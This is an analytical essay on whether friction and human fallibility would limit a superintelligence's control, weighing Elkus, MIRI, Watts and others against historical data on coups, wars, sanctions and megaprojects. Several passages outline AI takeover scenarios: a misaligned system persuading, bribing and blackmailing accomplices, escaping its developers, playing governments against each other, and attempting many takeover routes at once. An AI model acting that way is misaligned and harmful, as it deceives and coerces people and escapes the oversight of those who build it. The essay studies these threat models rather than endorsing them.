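# Human incompetence and fallibility as a limit on the control of powerful actors, including a superintelligence

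## The argument and what it would have to show

Governments, armies, companies and dictators often fail to achieve their goals. Wars that were meant to be short become long, officials fail to carry out reforms, and rulers act on overly favorable reports from frightened subordinates. Some writers on artificial intelligence treat this record as evidence about superintelligence, meaning an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. They argue that even people with armies and treasuries often lose control of events, so a very clever machine would too, and that scenarios in which it takes over the world are therefore less likely than they seem in theory. Their opponents reply that people fail for reasons specific to humans. Others expect a more capable actor to keep failing, but at different things.

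The takeover stories usually concern a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. But the question of how far an actor can get its way also applies to a system with good goals, since good intentions can fail too.

### A mastermind that needs people

Adam Elkus makes the argument most fully in *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, published in The New Atlantis in the summer of 2023. It argues against two stories. In the first, from the science writer Stuart Ritchie, a malevolent system with no body or direct access to the physical world works through the internet, persuading, bribing and blackmailing people until it has enough accomplices to cause a catastrophe. In the second, from LessWrong, a forum for debating the dangers of AI, a language model built to make money escapes its developers, wins the cooperation of China and Iran, sets Western governments against one another, and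 then exploits quarrels inside Beijing to get more computing power.

Both plots depend on other people, and Elkus objects that this is where plans go wrong. His main example is Vladimir Putin, who invaded Ukraine in 2022 relying on reports that matched what he wanted to hear. Elkus calls the problem friction, a term he takes from the Prussian soldier Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831). Friction covers the accidents, delays, false reports and resistance that separate a plan from its execution. In *On War*, Clausewitz gave the example of a traveller who expects to finish the last two stages of a day's journey by evening. At the second-to-last station he finds no fresh horses, or bad ones. Then he meets hills, poor roads and a dark night, and he is glad to arrive at all. Each mishap is ordinary, but they add up, and nobody planning the trip on a map would have included them.

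Elkus complains that in the takeover stories only the human beings meet friction. He collects cases in which people confounded machines. Uber and Lyft drivers colluded to trigger surge prices in the software that managed them. Much of the digital economy depends on counts of users, views and clicks, which people fake on a large scale, so a machine that learned about humanity from such data would learn much that is false. His most ambitious case is the Covid-19 pandemic. The public health community had enormous expertise and information-processing power but could not get Americans to wear masks reliably. Designing a good policy was easier than making it work, which would have required officials to predict and steer the public's reaction.

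The drivers beat a narrow pricing program on price, but the companies went on running the market. The mask case is stronger evidence, because lack of brainpower does not explain the failure. Elkus calls mask-wearing a far more trivial task than a hostile takeover, but that is doubtful, because masking needed the daily cooperation of hundreds of millions of people. A plot that needed forty accomplices would require far less cooperation, although it would be harder in most other ways.

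Elkus argues that the scenarios are bad fiction because in them human greed and unreason help the machine but never hinder it. He writes that none of his objections "decisively refute" the scenarios, and he does not want readers to dismiss the fear behind them.

### The premises, and who denies them

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Powerful human actors often fail to get what they intend.
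2. The causes of their failures are general features of the world, and not peculiarities of human beings.
3. A superintelligence would meet the same causes.
4. So a superintelligence would have only limited control over what happens.

Hardly anyone denies that powerful people often fail, but people disagree about how often and about which cases to count. Most rulers and generals in the historical record faced opponents about as clever as themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, prefers a comparison between unequal opponents. MIRI's *The Problem* likens a conflict between people and a superintelligence to one between an 11th-century army and a 21st-century one. The modern army would still win even though some of its messages would get lost and some of its vehicles would break down.

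MIRI's researchers also give grounds for doubting that the causes of human failure apply to other kinds of minds. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Computers can hold far more in working memory than a brain can, and the width of the human birth canal limited how large human brains could grow. If failures of planning come largely from brains being slow, small and distractible, the record of human failure is mostly evidence of the limits of brains.

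The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with this premise, at least for two abilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that remains however skilled the person or AI is, because the outcome is partly random. Their examples are forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. They think trained humans are already close to the limit in both, and they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform them. Ritchie's mastermind has to persuade people to act against their own interests, so its chances of success depend heavily on whether this prediction is right.

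A critic can also grant that the causes are general but deny that a superintelligence would have to face them. MIRI observes that people stopped bargaining with horses once they had cars. Similarly, a superintelligence would stop hiring human scientists once it could build more computing clusters and run more copies of itself. It would then have no subordinates, so friction between a ruler and his subordinates would not limit it. This reply is weakest for the early period, when people still have to build the clusters, power stations and robots. Until machines can do all of that, the system depends on people in the way Elkus describes.

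Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because it leaves open how limited the actor's control would be. In *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, the defence analyst and former US Air Force officer Barry Watts (2004) argued that friction will survive any advance in technology. He also held that the outcome of a fight depends on the difference in friction between the two sides rather than the amount either side suffers, and that a small difference can have very large consequences. A superintelligence could therefore blunder a great deal and still beat opponents who blundered more. The people trying to contain it would be powerful actors too, with their own garbled orders and bad information. Elkus partly concedes this when he notes that engineers cannot reliably get machines without minds to behave as they wish.

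Repeated attempts raise a similar problem. MIRI points out that a superintelligence could prepare many routes to a takeover at once and would need only one to work. Suppose it makes ten independent attempts, each with a 20 percent chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89 percent. The independence assumption favors the superintelligence, since a failed attempt warns the defenders and one obstacle may block all ten routes.

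### Three kinds of cause

Much of the disagreement about whether the causes of failure are general comes from grouping different kinds of causes together. Some failures come from defects of the actor, such as limited attention, bias and fatigue. Others come from defects of the actor's instruments, meaning the subordinates, institutions and machines that carry out its decisions. The rest come from features of the world, chiefly the resistance of other people and the unpredictability of events. One can tell them apart by asking whether the plan would still fail if a tireless and unbiased planner had the same instruments and faced the same opponents and events.

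A defect of the human actor disappears when a machine takes that person's place. Watts writes that people under stress ignore more data and mistake more noise for information. Nothing about the world requires a planner to do that, so a general's exhaustion is not evidence about a machine. An AI system may well have defects of its own, but we would have to study AI systems to find out.

Whether the failings of a planner's instruments would also limit an AI system depends on which instruments it uses. Clausewitz wrote that an army looks like a simple machine but consists entirely of individuals, the least important of whom can cause a delay. An AI system that commanded the same army would be limited by the same soldiers' failings, while one that worked through copies of itself would be limited instead by whatever failings the copies had.

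Features of the world lie outside the actor, so a more capable actor still faces them. Clausewitz's examples are fog that hides the enemy and rain that stretches a three-hour march to eight. Watts adds a more general mechanism, nonlinearity, by which differences too small to detect before a battle can grow until they change the result. More intelligence would not make those differences detectable. An opponent who intends to resist also remains, whoever gives the orders.

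Such causes carry over, but they need not limit every actor equally. Fog stopped a Prussian battery from firing at the right moment, but it hinders an army with radar much less. Watts recounts that in the 1991 Gulf War, two prototype American surveillance aircraft tracked vehicles across large areas of terrain, giving ground commanders a view they had seldom if ever had before.

Watts's case for the permanence of friction shows why it matters whether failures come from an actor's instruments or from the world. He attributes friction to human limits, to relevant information being scattered across places and minds, and to nonlinearity. The presence of human beings, with their frailties and purposes, seems to him enough on its own to make friction impossible to eliminate. That is a strong argument about an army of people, but it does not apply to an AI system that acts without people, so the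 case there has to rest on scattered information and unpredictability. Elkus's examples need the same distinction. The mask campaign failed partly because the agencies gave inconsistent messages, which is a defect of instruments, and partly because the public reacted in ways that officials did not foresee, which is a feature of the world. The strength of the argument from human failure depends on what share of failures would remain if an AI system replaced the people, and Elkus does not estimate that share.

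### Power without control

From here on, "power" means the capacity to cause large effects in the world, intended or not, and "control" means the degree to which what happens matches what the actor intended. (Writers on AI safety often use "control" for people's hold over AI systems, which is a special case with people as the actor.) An actor can have a great deal of power and little control. Narayanan and Kapoor, who define power as "the ability to modify one's environment", remark that modern humans can alter the planet and its climate although their bodies hardly differ from those of their ancestors. Climate warming is an example of power with little control, because nobody intended it.

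The definition of superintelligence needs to leave power out. MIRI defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones", which settles by definition much of what Elkus disputes. Narayanan and Kapoor, at the opposite extreme, see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people working with the help of AI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, rejects that view in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which argues against the thesis that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". A definition in terms of cognitive tasks alone leaves open whether superintelligence brings power, since a system could outperform everyone at those tasks and still be unable to get, for example, a building permit.

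The distinction between power and control matters most for safety, because limits on a superintelligence's control would not necessarily limit the harm it does. The coronavirus that spread despite the mask campaign killed millions of people without planning or controlling anything. Clausewitz made a similar point about commanders when he wrote that a powerful iron will overcomes friction but crushes the military machine along with the obstacles. MIRI expects that a superintelligence could kill people as a by-product of its activity. Machinery that copies itself fast enough could make the Earth uninhabitable through waste and heat, without the system having to outwit or persuade any human.

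Some goals do require control over people. A system that wanted to govern a population, or to keep human-run power stations supplying its computers, would need many people to do particular things at particular times. The friction Elkus describes would seriously hinder those plans. It also gives a far-sighted system a reason not to wreck the economy it depends on, at least until it has a replacement. But it doesn't protect against a system that misjudges its position and does the damage anyway.

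### What the answer could be

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that sceptical arguments of this kind can establish only limited conclusions. He wrote in November 2026, just after a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He defends what he calls responsible scepticism, which means accepting that AI is improving very fast while doubting that superintelligence will arrive and remake the world within a few years. Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics but knows of no knockdown argument on their side. He thinks their arguments show at most that AI will improve itself more slowly than the believers expect, that superintelligence will be patchier and less powerful, and that change will be more gradual.

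Elkus's argument mostly fits that description, because friction slows things down. To do more than that, friction would have to be insurmountable at some step the system could not avoid, such as one that needed the consent of people who would never give it.

That leaves three answers to test. Fallibility may restrain a superintelligence, which requires both that most failures come from the world and that the harms people fear depend on control. Or a superintelligence may largely escape the problem, if most failures come from tired, biased leaders and the unreliable people who work for them. Or the failures may move elsewhere. Watts expected that military technology that suppressed friction in one area would make it "balloon" in others, often in ways nobody could foresee. His example is the digital network that lets a commander see the whole battlefield on a screen, where an enemy who gets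 into the network can change what the commander sees. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (Gardner, 2024) similarly concludes that newer sensors, networks and autonomous weapons appear to reduce some kinds of friction while amplifying others and perhaps adding new ones.

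## How often powerful actors get what they want

The argument from human failure starts from the claim that powerful actors often fail to get what they want. Scholars in several fields have measured how often governments and companies achieve specific goals. The success rates they report range from one in two hundred for large projects to almost nine in ten for strong armies in the early nineteenth century. Much of that variation comes from which cases the researchers chose and how they defined success.

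### Overthrowing foreign governments

In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke used declassified documents to identify 64 covert and six open American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. She counted a covert attempt as a success if American-backed forces came to power during the operation, which happened in 25 cases, or 39 percent. Four of the six open attempts put American-backed forces in power.

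The success rate depended heavily on the method. Sponsoring a coup worked in 9 of 13 cases, and secretly helping a party in an election worked in 12 of 16. Supporting dissidents worked in only 4 of 35, and no assassination plot succeeded. Dissidents facing a strong state needed a lot of help, and large operations are hard to hide. Herbert Weisshart, a CIA officer who worked on several of these operations, estimated a 50 percent chance that security forces had penetrated an anti-Soviet cell of just ten people.

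The attempts also succeeded more often against governments that threatened the United States less. American-backed forces took power in 70 percent of the attempts against US allies, 43 percent of those against nonaligned countries and 10 percent of those against Soviet allies.

Other reasonable ways of counting would change the overall figure. Thirteen of the 39 failures come from one campaign, begun in 1949, to support resistance groups in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, because O'Rourke counts each country or Soviet republic separately. Counting them as one failure raises the success rate to 25 of 52, or 48 percent. But some of the successes would probably have happened without American help. The parties that the United States funded in France, Italy and Japan were already ahead in the polls, and the Polish trade union Solidarity had over nine million members before covert aid arrived.

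Washington put friends in power to get governments that would cooperate with it. In the ten years after a successful operation, the chance of a military dispute between the United States and the target was 5.6 percent, about the same as the 5.2 percent for countries where it had not intervened. After a failed operation, the chance was 50 percent. The United States did not pick its targets at random, so part of that gap may reflect earlier quarrels, but O'Rourke found the same pattern when she compared the targets with similar countries. She argues that a new leader faces the same domestic pressures as the old one. Leaders who served American interests anyway became unpopular, and rivals violently removed roughly half of all the leaders the United States had installed.

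In *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of scholarly reviews of the book, the reviewers find it puzzling that Washington kept using a method that usually failed. Joshua Rovner suggests that leaders may have knowingly taken long shots because they could deny responsibility if things went wrong. If so, the 39 percent partly reflects which risks American leaders were willing to take. An attempt with a one-in-five chance of success can be worth making if leaders have little to lose and enough to gain. Ryan Grauer still doubts that these attempts were worth making, given how badly relations went afterwards.

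### Strong armies against weak ones

Powerful actors fare better in wars against much weaker opponents. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), Ivan Arreguin-Toft examined 200 such wars fought between 1800 and 2003, each with at least a thousand battle deaths a year, and found that the strong side won 71.5 percent of them. He measured a side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the strong side's figure because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. He counted a war as unequal only if the halved figure was still at least five times the weak side's.

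The threshold is lower than it sounds because the measure multiplies two quantities. A country meets it with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent, and an opponent at that disadvantage is far from helpless.

The strong side's share of victories fell over time, from 88.2 percent in 1800–49 to 79.5 percent in 1850–99, 65.1 percent in 1900–49 and 48.8 percent in 1950–99. Each period contains only 34 to 78 wars, so the figures are rough, but the decline is large. The overall figure of 71.5 percent also includes the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which the United States had only recently begun, and it is consistent with the figures for the separate periods only if both wars count as victories for the strong side. The Taliban retook Kabul in 2021, so someone scoring the Afghan war today might well score it differently.

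Arreguin-Toft argues that the match between the two sides' strategies matters more than their relative strength. Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson (2009) offer another explanation in *Rage Against the Machines*. They studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and also found that governments had become much less likely to win. They blame mechanization, which they argue made armies more powerful but worse informed. Soldiers who lived off the land had to deal with local people and learned who the insurgents were, while soldiers in vehicles with long supply lines learned much less.

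*War Aims and War Outcomes* (Sullivan 2007) examines what major powers were trying to achieve in military interventions since 1945. They did well when force alone could achieve the aim, as in seizing territory or removing a government. They did worse when the aim required the other side to change its behavior, because the weaker side could keep refusing for as long as it was willing to suffer. This finding helps explain why the United States defeated Iraq's army within weeks in 2003 but then struggled for years to establish the order it wanted.

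### One tool, many success rates

Economic sanctions are almost entirely attempts to make someone else comply, and researchers have counted them more often than anything else in this section. The best-known count is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007). *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) re-examined an earlier edition of it case by case. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) added cases in which a government threatened sanctions, whether or not it imposed them. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) used official statements to judge whether each set of sanctions had met its declared aims.

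| Count | Cases | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 episodes or phases, 1914–2000 | Goal at least partly met, with a real contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| Pape | 115 cases, 1914–1990 | Target made the demanded concession, and force does not explain it | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict | 1,412 threats and sanctions, 1945–2005 | Target gave way fully or partly | 27% |
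| Morgan and colleagues, broad | The 1,024 of those with a known outcome | Target gave way, or the sides negotiated a settlement | 56% |
| Felbermayr and colleagues | 455 cases with human rights among the declared aims, 1950–2023 | Official statements indicated total or partial success | About 40%, with another 40% still in force |

Hufbauer and colleagues gave each sanctions case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got the policy change it wanted and one for how much sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A goal that the sender fully achieved (4) with only minor help from sanctions (2) scores 8 and counts as a failure, while a partial result (3) with a modest contribution from sanctions (3) scores 9 and counts as a success. By this measure, sanctions succeeded in 51 percent of cases with modest demands, such as freeing a political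 prisoner, and in about 30 percent of cases where the sender sought regime change or another major policy change.

Pape accepted only 5 of the 40 successes that the earlier edition had claimed. He attributed 18 to the direct or indirect use of force. In 8 more he found no evidence that the target had conceded, 6 were not economic sanctions by his definition, and 3 were indeterminate. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the original study, disputed his recount, and he defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). Part of their disagreement is about which question to ask. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions work on their own, but a government can also get what it wants by combining sanctions with a military threat. His low figure is therefore good evidence about whether sanctions work alone, but weak evidence about how often the governments that use them succeed.

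The counts are more consistent in showing that having a larger economy did little to help the sender. In the cases Hufbauer and colleagues studied, the median sender's economy was about 105 times as large as the target's, but senders 200 times larger were about as likely to succeed as senders 10 times larger. Sanctions usually do serious economic harm, as Felbermayr and colleagues show in their review of the research, but the harm often fails to change policy. When Western governments sanctioned Russia in 2022, almost all scholars expected economic damage but no withdrawal from Ukraine.

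### Missed forecasts

Failure is also common where there is no enemy. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has collected data on more than 16,000 of them, including dams, railways, computer systems and Olympic Games. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), written with the journalist Dan Gardner, he reports that 47.9 percent finished on or under budget. Only 8.5 percent met both budget and schedule, and 0.5 percent met budget, schedule and promised benefits.

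The 0.5 percent figure is the lowest in this literature, and it comes from a very strict standard. A bridge that opens a month late and 2 percent over budget counts as a miss even if it carries traffic for a century. The Sydney Opera House cost about fourteen times its original estimate and opened ten years late, but few Australians would call it a failure. The data mainly measure how well planners predict cost, time and use, which is one part of control. They are much weaker evidence about whether people can build what they set out to build.

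The size of a cost overrun also depends on the starting point. Flyvbjerg compares the final cost with the budget at the time of the decision to build. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era*, object that early estimates often describe a smaller or different project and that overruns look much smaller when measured from the signing of the contract. Flyvbjerg himself thinks many promoters deliberately understate costs to get approval. This makes overruns even weaker evidence of incompetence, because a promoter who misleads the public in this way and gets the railway built has done what he intended.

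Some kinds of project stay much closer to budget than others. Flyvbjerg finds average cost overruns of 157 percent for the Olympics and 120 percent for nuclear power stations, but only 13 percent for wind farms and 1 percent for solar farms. Solar farm builders install the same small unit many times and can correct early mistakes cheaply. A host city usually builds its Olympic venues once, to a fixed deadline, with few people who have done it before.

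### What changes when the leader dies

If organizations mostly run themselves, it should matter little who leads them. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) tested this for countries in *Do Leaders Matter?* Comparing growth under different leaders can't isolate a leader's effect, because a bad economy can itself bring down a government. Jones and Olken therefore studied 57 leaders since the Second World War who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They checked whether growth changed after the death by more than it normally varies from one period to the next.

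Jones and Olken found that a leader one standard deviation better than average, meaning better than roughly five in six leaders, raised annual economic growth by about 1.5 percentage points. The effect came mainly from autocracies. They found no clear effect in democracies, where courts, parliaments and parties constrain the leader.

Their result is evidence that powerful people affect events. It doesn't show that they control them, because the method detects any change in growth, whether or not the leader wanted it. Mao Zedong's death in 1976 is one of their cases. China's economy grew far faster under his successors, and Mao had certainly not intended the famine that followed his Great Leap Forward. An unchecked ruler can do great good or great harm, and the growth figures don't measure how often the outcome matched the ruler's plan.

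In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Jones and Olken counted 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59, about one in five, killed the leader. Killing an autocrat made a move toward democracy more likely than a failed attempt did, but the assassin had hardly any say over who took power.

### A rich group that mostly failed

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect led by Shoko Asahara, wanted to kill on a large scale. It had plenty of money and thousands of followers, including trained scientists. In 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The attack fell far short of what Asahara wanted, and the sect's attempts to use biological weapons failed altogether.

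For *Aum Shinrikyo* (Center for a New American Security, 2011), Richard Danzig, Marc Sageman and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the sect. They concluded that its strict hierarchy helped it start and fund its weapons programs but distorted the work afterwards. Asahara, the sect's leader, needed nobody's approval, so projects began quickly. He gave them to trusted senior followers, chosen more for loyalty than suitability. Secrecy shut out people who might have spotted mistakes. Members persuaded, isolated or killed those who objected, so few people were willing to tell Asahara that something was not working. The police were slow and unfocused, but even weak pressure disrupted the sect, and its leaders rushed the subway attack because they expected a raid.

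Almost all of these were defects in the means the sect relied on, especially its people and how they dealt with one another, so we can infer little from them about how a group without those defects would have fared. Danzig and colleagues also warn against taking comfort from the failure, comparing the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty.

### When powerful actors succeeded

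The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows that a determined state can achieve something nobody has done before. The US Army took over the work in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. Some of the methods failed, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had enough money to pay for several approaches at once, so no single failure could stop him. The project cost far more than early estimates had predicted.

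The government and scientists behind the Manhattan Project did not fully control its results. Soviet spies passed its secrets to Moscow, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Many of the scientists had joined to get the bomb before Germany did, but Germany surrendered before the bomb was ready. Some of them then tried and failed to influence how the government used it.

The campaign to eradicate smallpox succeeded more completely. The World Health Organization (WHO) intensified it in 1967, when the disease was infecting more than ten million people a year, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Health workers had planned to vaccinate whole populations. When that proved too slow in many places, they learned to find each outbreak quickly and vaccinate the people around it. Dozens of governments, including Cold War rivals, and enormous numbers of villagers had to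 cooperate. The campaign's success contrasts with the failed mask campaign that Adam Elkus describes.

But the same organization launched a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955 and gave up that goal in 1969. Its competence had not changed much between the two campaigns. Smallpox is visible on the skin, has no animal host, and can be prevented for years with one vaccination. Malaria is spread by mosquitoes, which evolved resistance to the insecticides. The difficulty of the problem explains more of the difference in outcome than the skill of the people working on it.

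Governments have also kept large secrets for a long time. About ten thousand people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center, during the Second World War, and the public learned little about their main achievement until 1974. Each of them needed only to stay silent, and most knew only a small part of the work.

Conquests by small forces are the most dramatic successes. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men, and Hernán Cortés had begun his conquest of the Aztec empire with around 500. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that a modest advantage in technology and experience can be enough to take over a much larger society. But smallpox had weakened both men's opponents, and the Incas had just fought a civil war. Cortés also fought alongside tens of thousands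 of indigenous allies who already had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs.

We remember the expeditions that worked, so estimating a small force's chances from Cortés and Pizarro alone would give a badly inflated answer. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men. Only four members of the expedition eventually reached Mexico alive.

It is hard to find one thing that all these successes share. The bomb makers and the vaccinators could quickly tell whether an attempt had worked, and they had enough resources or time to try another approach. The codebreakers and the conquerors faced opponents who did not understand the threat until late. None of the four depended on persuading a well-informed opponent to give up something it valued, which is what sanctions and many wars require.

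### Why the counts mislead

Powerful actors seldom need to make a visible effort to get easy things. Daniel Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argued that this distorts the record on sanctions. A country that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has reason to concede as soon as it is threatened, so the sanctions that are imposed fall mostly on countries that are unwilling to concede. In support of this, Morgan and colleagues found that 262 of 576 successes (45 percent), under their broad definition of success, came at the threat stage.

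A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a great power wants concessions from a hundred smaller countries. Sixty agree when asked, and twenty more agree when threatened. It imposes sanctions on the remaining twenty, and seven of those give in. A study of imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 35 percent, but the great power got its way 87 times out of 100. The true proportions are unknown because nobody keeps a list of requests that met no resistance.

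Failures also distort the record by attracting more attention than successes. Early studies of sanctions concentrated on prominent cases, and Morgan and colleagues point out that these were prominent because they had dragged on without success. In domestic policy, a stalled jobs program in Oakland, California, became the subject of a classic book on why government plans fail, while hardly anyone writes about the pensions the US government pays to tens of millions of people every month. Secret successes are even harder to count. On the podcast Book Club with Jeffrey Sachs, O'Rourke said that she required at least three primary government documents for each operation and did not think she had found every case. Her list omits operations that stayed secret, which may have gone better than the ones that leaked.

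Real aims often differ from stated ones, which can bias a count of successes in either direction. A government may impose sanctions mainly to show voters that it is doing something. Hufbauer and colleagues count such a case as a failure if the target does not change its policy, even though the government got what it wanted. Officials can also declare victory to end a policy that has achieved little. Felbermayr and colleagues advise caution about announcements made after many years, because aims may have changed.

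Failure rates are also hard to interpret when rivals compete, because one side's failure is usually the other side's success. In the 28.5 percent of wars that strong armies lost, weak armies got what they wanted. If two perfectly competent powers fought each other repeatedly, each would still win only about half the time. O'Rourke describes something close to this in the nonaligned countries, where the United States and the Soviet Union usually backed opposite sides and their efforts canceled out. These defeats are evidence that the opponents were capable too, but they are little guide to how either power would do against someone much weaker or less skilled. MIRI has that kind of mismatch in mind when it imagines a modern army fighting a medieval one.

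### How far the first premise holds

Large resources do not guarantee obedience. When one government tries to force another to make a major change, it succeeds perhaps a third of the time by the higher estimates, and being vastly richer adds little to its chances. Planners also predict the cost and timing of large projects badly. Elkus has good reason to complain about stories in which everyone does what the mastermind needs.

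Strong armies won most of their wars, American-backed coups mostly succeeded, and states have carried out some extremely difficult technical projects, so the record does not show that powerful actors are usually ineffective. The counts also leave out most of what powerful actors get without a struggle. I would not use these data to put a single number on human effectiveness, and no one who has compiled them does.

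As MIRI points out, successes also accumulate over repeated attempts. Washington succeeded in 39 percent of its attempts, which put American-backed forces in power 25 times in about four decades. Success rates were low mostly where an informed opponent had to give up something important, so a plan that avoids that step would face better odds than the averages suggest.

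## Whether intelligence is what makes an actor powerful

Historical governments and armies began with territory, money and people who took their orders. A superintelligence might begin with little besides its intelligence, so its prospects depend on how much power intelligence can bring. Writers who fear a takeover tend to think it can bring a great deal. Others think power comes mostly from other sources, and that a highly intelligent machine could remain as marginal as most highly intelligent people.

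### Stalin and the physicists

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The person he was talking to asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel conceded the point. By his definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel had in effect defined intelligence as power, which makes it trivially true that a superintelligence would be powerful.

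Defining intelligence as skill at abstract reasoning avoids this problem, but the most powerful people clearly don't have the most of it, since physicists don't run the world. Patel suspects that extreme power is even less closely related to this kind of intelligence than to height. He thinks power comes from the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with you. An American president has it because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate. He argues that companies currently train AI to be very good at valuable tasks such as coding, and that this has little to do with gaining power. He doesn't deny that an AI could seek power, or that a digital mind could have whatever skills Trump has.

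Stalin's career partly supports Patel's argument. In 1922 he became general secretary of the Communist Party, which let him influence appointments. With his appointees filling the party, he defeated Leon Trotsky, who had built the Red Army and was a far better writer and speaker. But choosing loyal people, hiding one's aims and waiting for rivals to quarrel are mental skills too. A commenter on Patel's essay argues that an AI could learn them, and so combine a great physicist's grasp of theory with a politician's feel for people. A superintelligence would by definition have such skills. Patel's argument therefore applies better to a system that is brilliant at science and mediocre at politics, which current training might well produce.

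Other readers objected that intelligence can matter a lot even if the most powerful people are not the cleverest. One asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Great power also takes luck, ambition, charm and a tolerance for risk, and few people have all of these. Suppose that IQ and power both followed bell curves in a population of a million, with a correlation of 0.5, which is strong for social science. The most powerful person would have an expected IQ of about 136, and roughly 7,500 others would score higher.

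### The Swedish army's test scores

Patel's guess about height can be checked against Swedish military records, because for decades the army tested almost every man at about age 18. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), linked the results for 1.3 million men to their later careers, including about 26,000 who became chief executives. The records include each man's height, his score on a test of reasoning, and a psychologist's rating of traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

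The median chief executive of a large company scored higher than 83 percent of men on the reasoning test, equivalent to an IQ of about 114, and higher than 92 percent on the psychologist's rating. He was taller than 74 percent. Doctors, lawyers and engineers had slightly higher reasoning scores than these executives. When Adams and colleagues estimated how much each trait helped a man become a chief executive, the psychologist's rating received 58 percent of the weight, reasoning 31 percent and height 12 percent. A centimeter of height helped about as much as nine-tenths of an IQ point. So Patel's guess is wrong for chief executives, though not absurd.

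For every man who ran a large company, more than a hundred other managers had a better combination of the three traits. The traits also explained only about a tenth of these executives' extra pay. PsyPost's *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall* reports a similar pattern in a study of 59,387 Swedish men. Men with higher intelligence scores generally earned more, but this relationship did not hold among the very highest earners.

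The same army tests also cover politicians. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, found that average ability rises from unsuccessful candidates for Swedish municipal councils to councillors, then mayors, then members of parliament. Mayors and members of parliament compare well with people in elite professions, and politicians score higher than their own siblings, so family background does not explain the difference. But Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, despite the mayors' lower average scores, and municipalities spend about a quarter of national income.

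In both careers, intelligence helps people reach positions of power but has little effect on who gets the most power. This finding is hard to extend to a superintelligence because the registers compare people within the normal human range who were competing for a fixed number of jobs. None of the men tested could read a company's entire correspondence in a morning or do the work of ten thousand people at once. An AI that could do those things might gain influence without holding any office.

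### Clever groups

Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, which helped it build an empire. Patel draws on the economist Garett Jones, whose book *Hive Mind* (2015) contrasts the effects of individual and national test scores. In research with W. Joel Schneider, Jones found that one extra IQ point goes with about 1 percent higher wages for an individual but about 6 percent higher income per head for a country. He argues that people with higher scores save more and cooperate more readily, which benefits their neighbors as well as themselves.

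The 6 percent figure is weak evidence. Many of the national IQ scores come from a collection by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who relied on small or unrepresentative samples for some countries and filled gaps with estimates from neighboring ones. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the studies of sub-Saharan Africa in 2010 and estimated an average of about 82, while Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70. Wealth also raises scores, through better schooling, nutrition and health. In many countries average scores rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain.

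The case of Trevithick doesn't depend on those scores, and even without them it is plausible that inventive people achieve more together. Patel concludes that automated firms, with AI systems as all their workers and managers, will outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism. He thinks this is more likely than a single AI outthinking the world.

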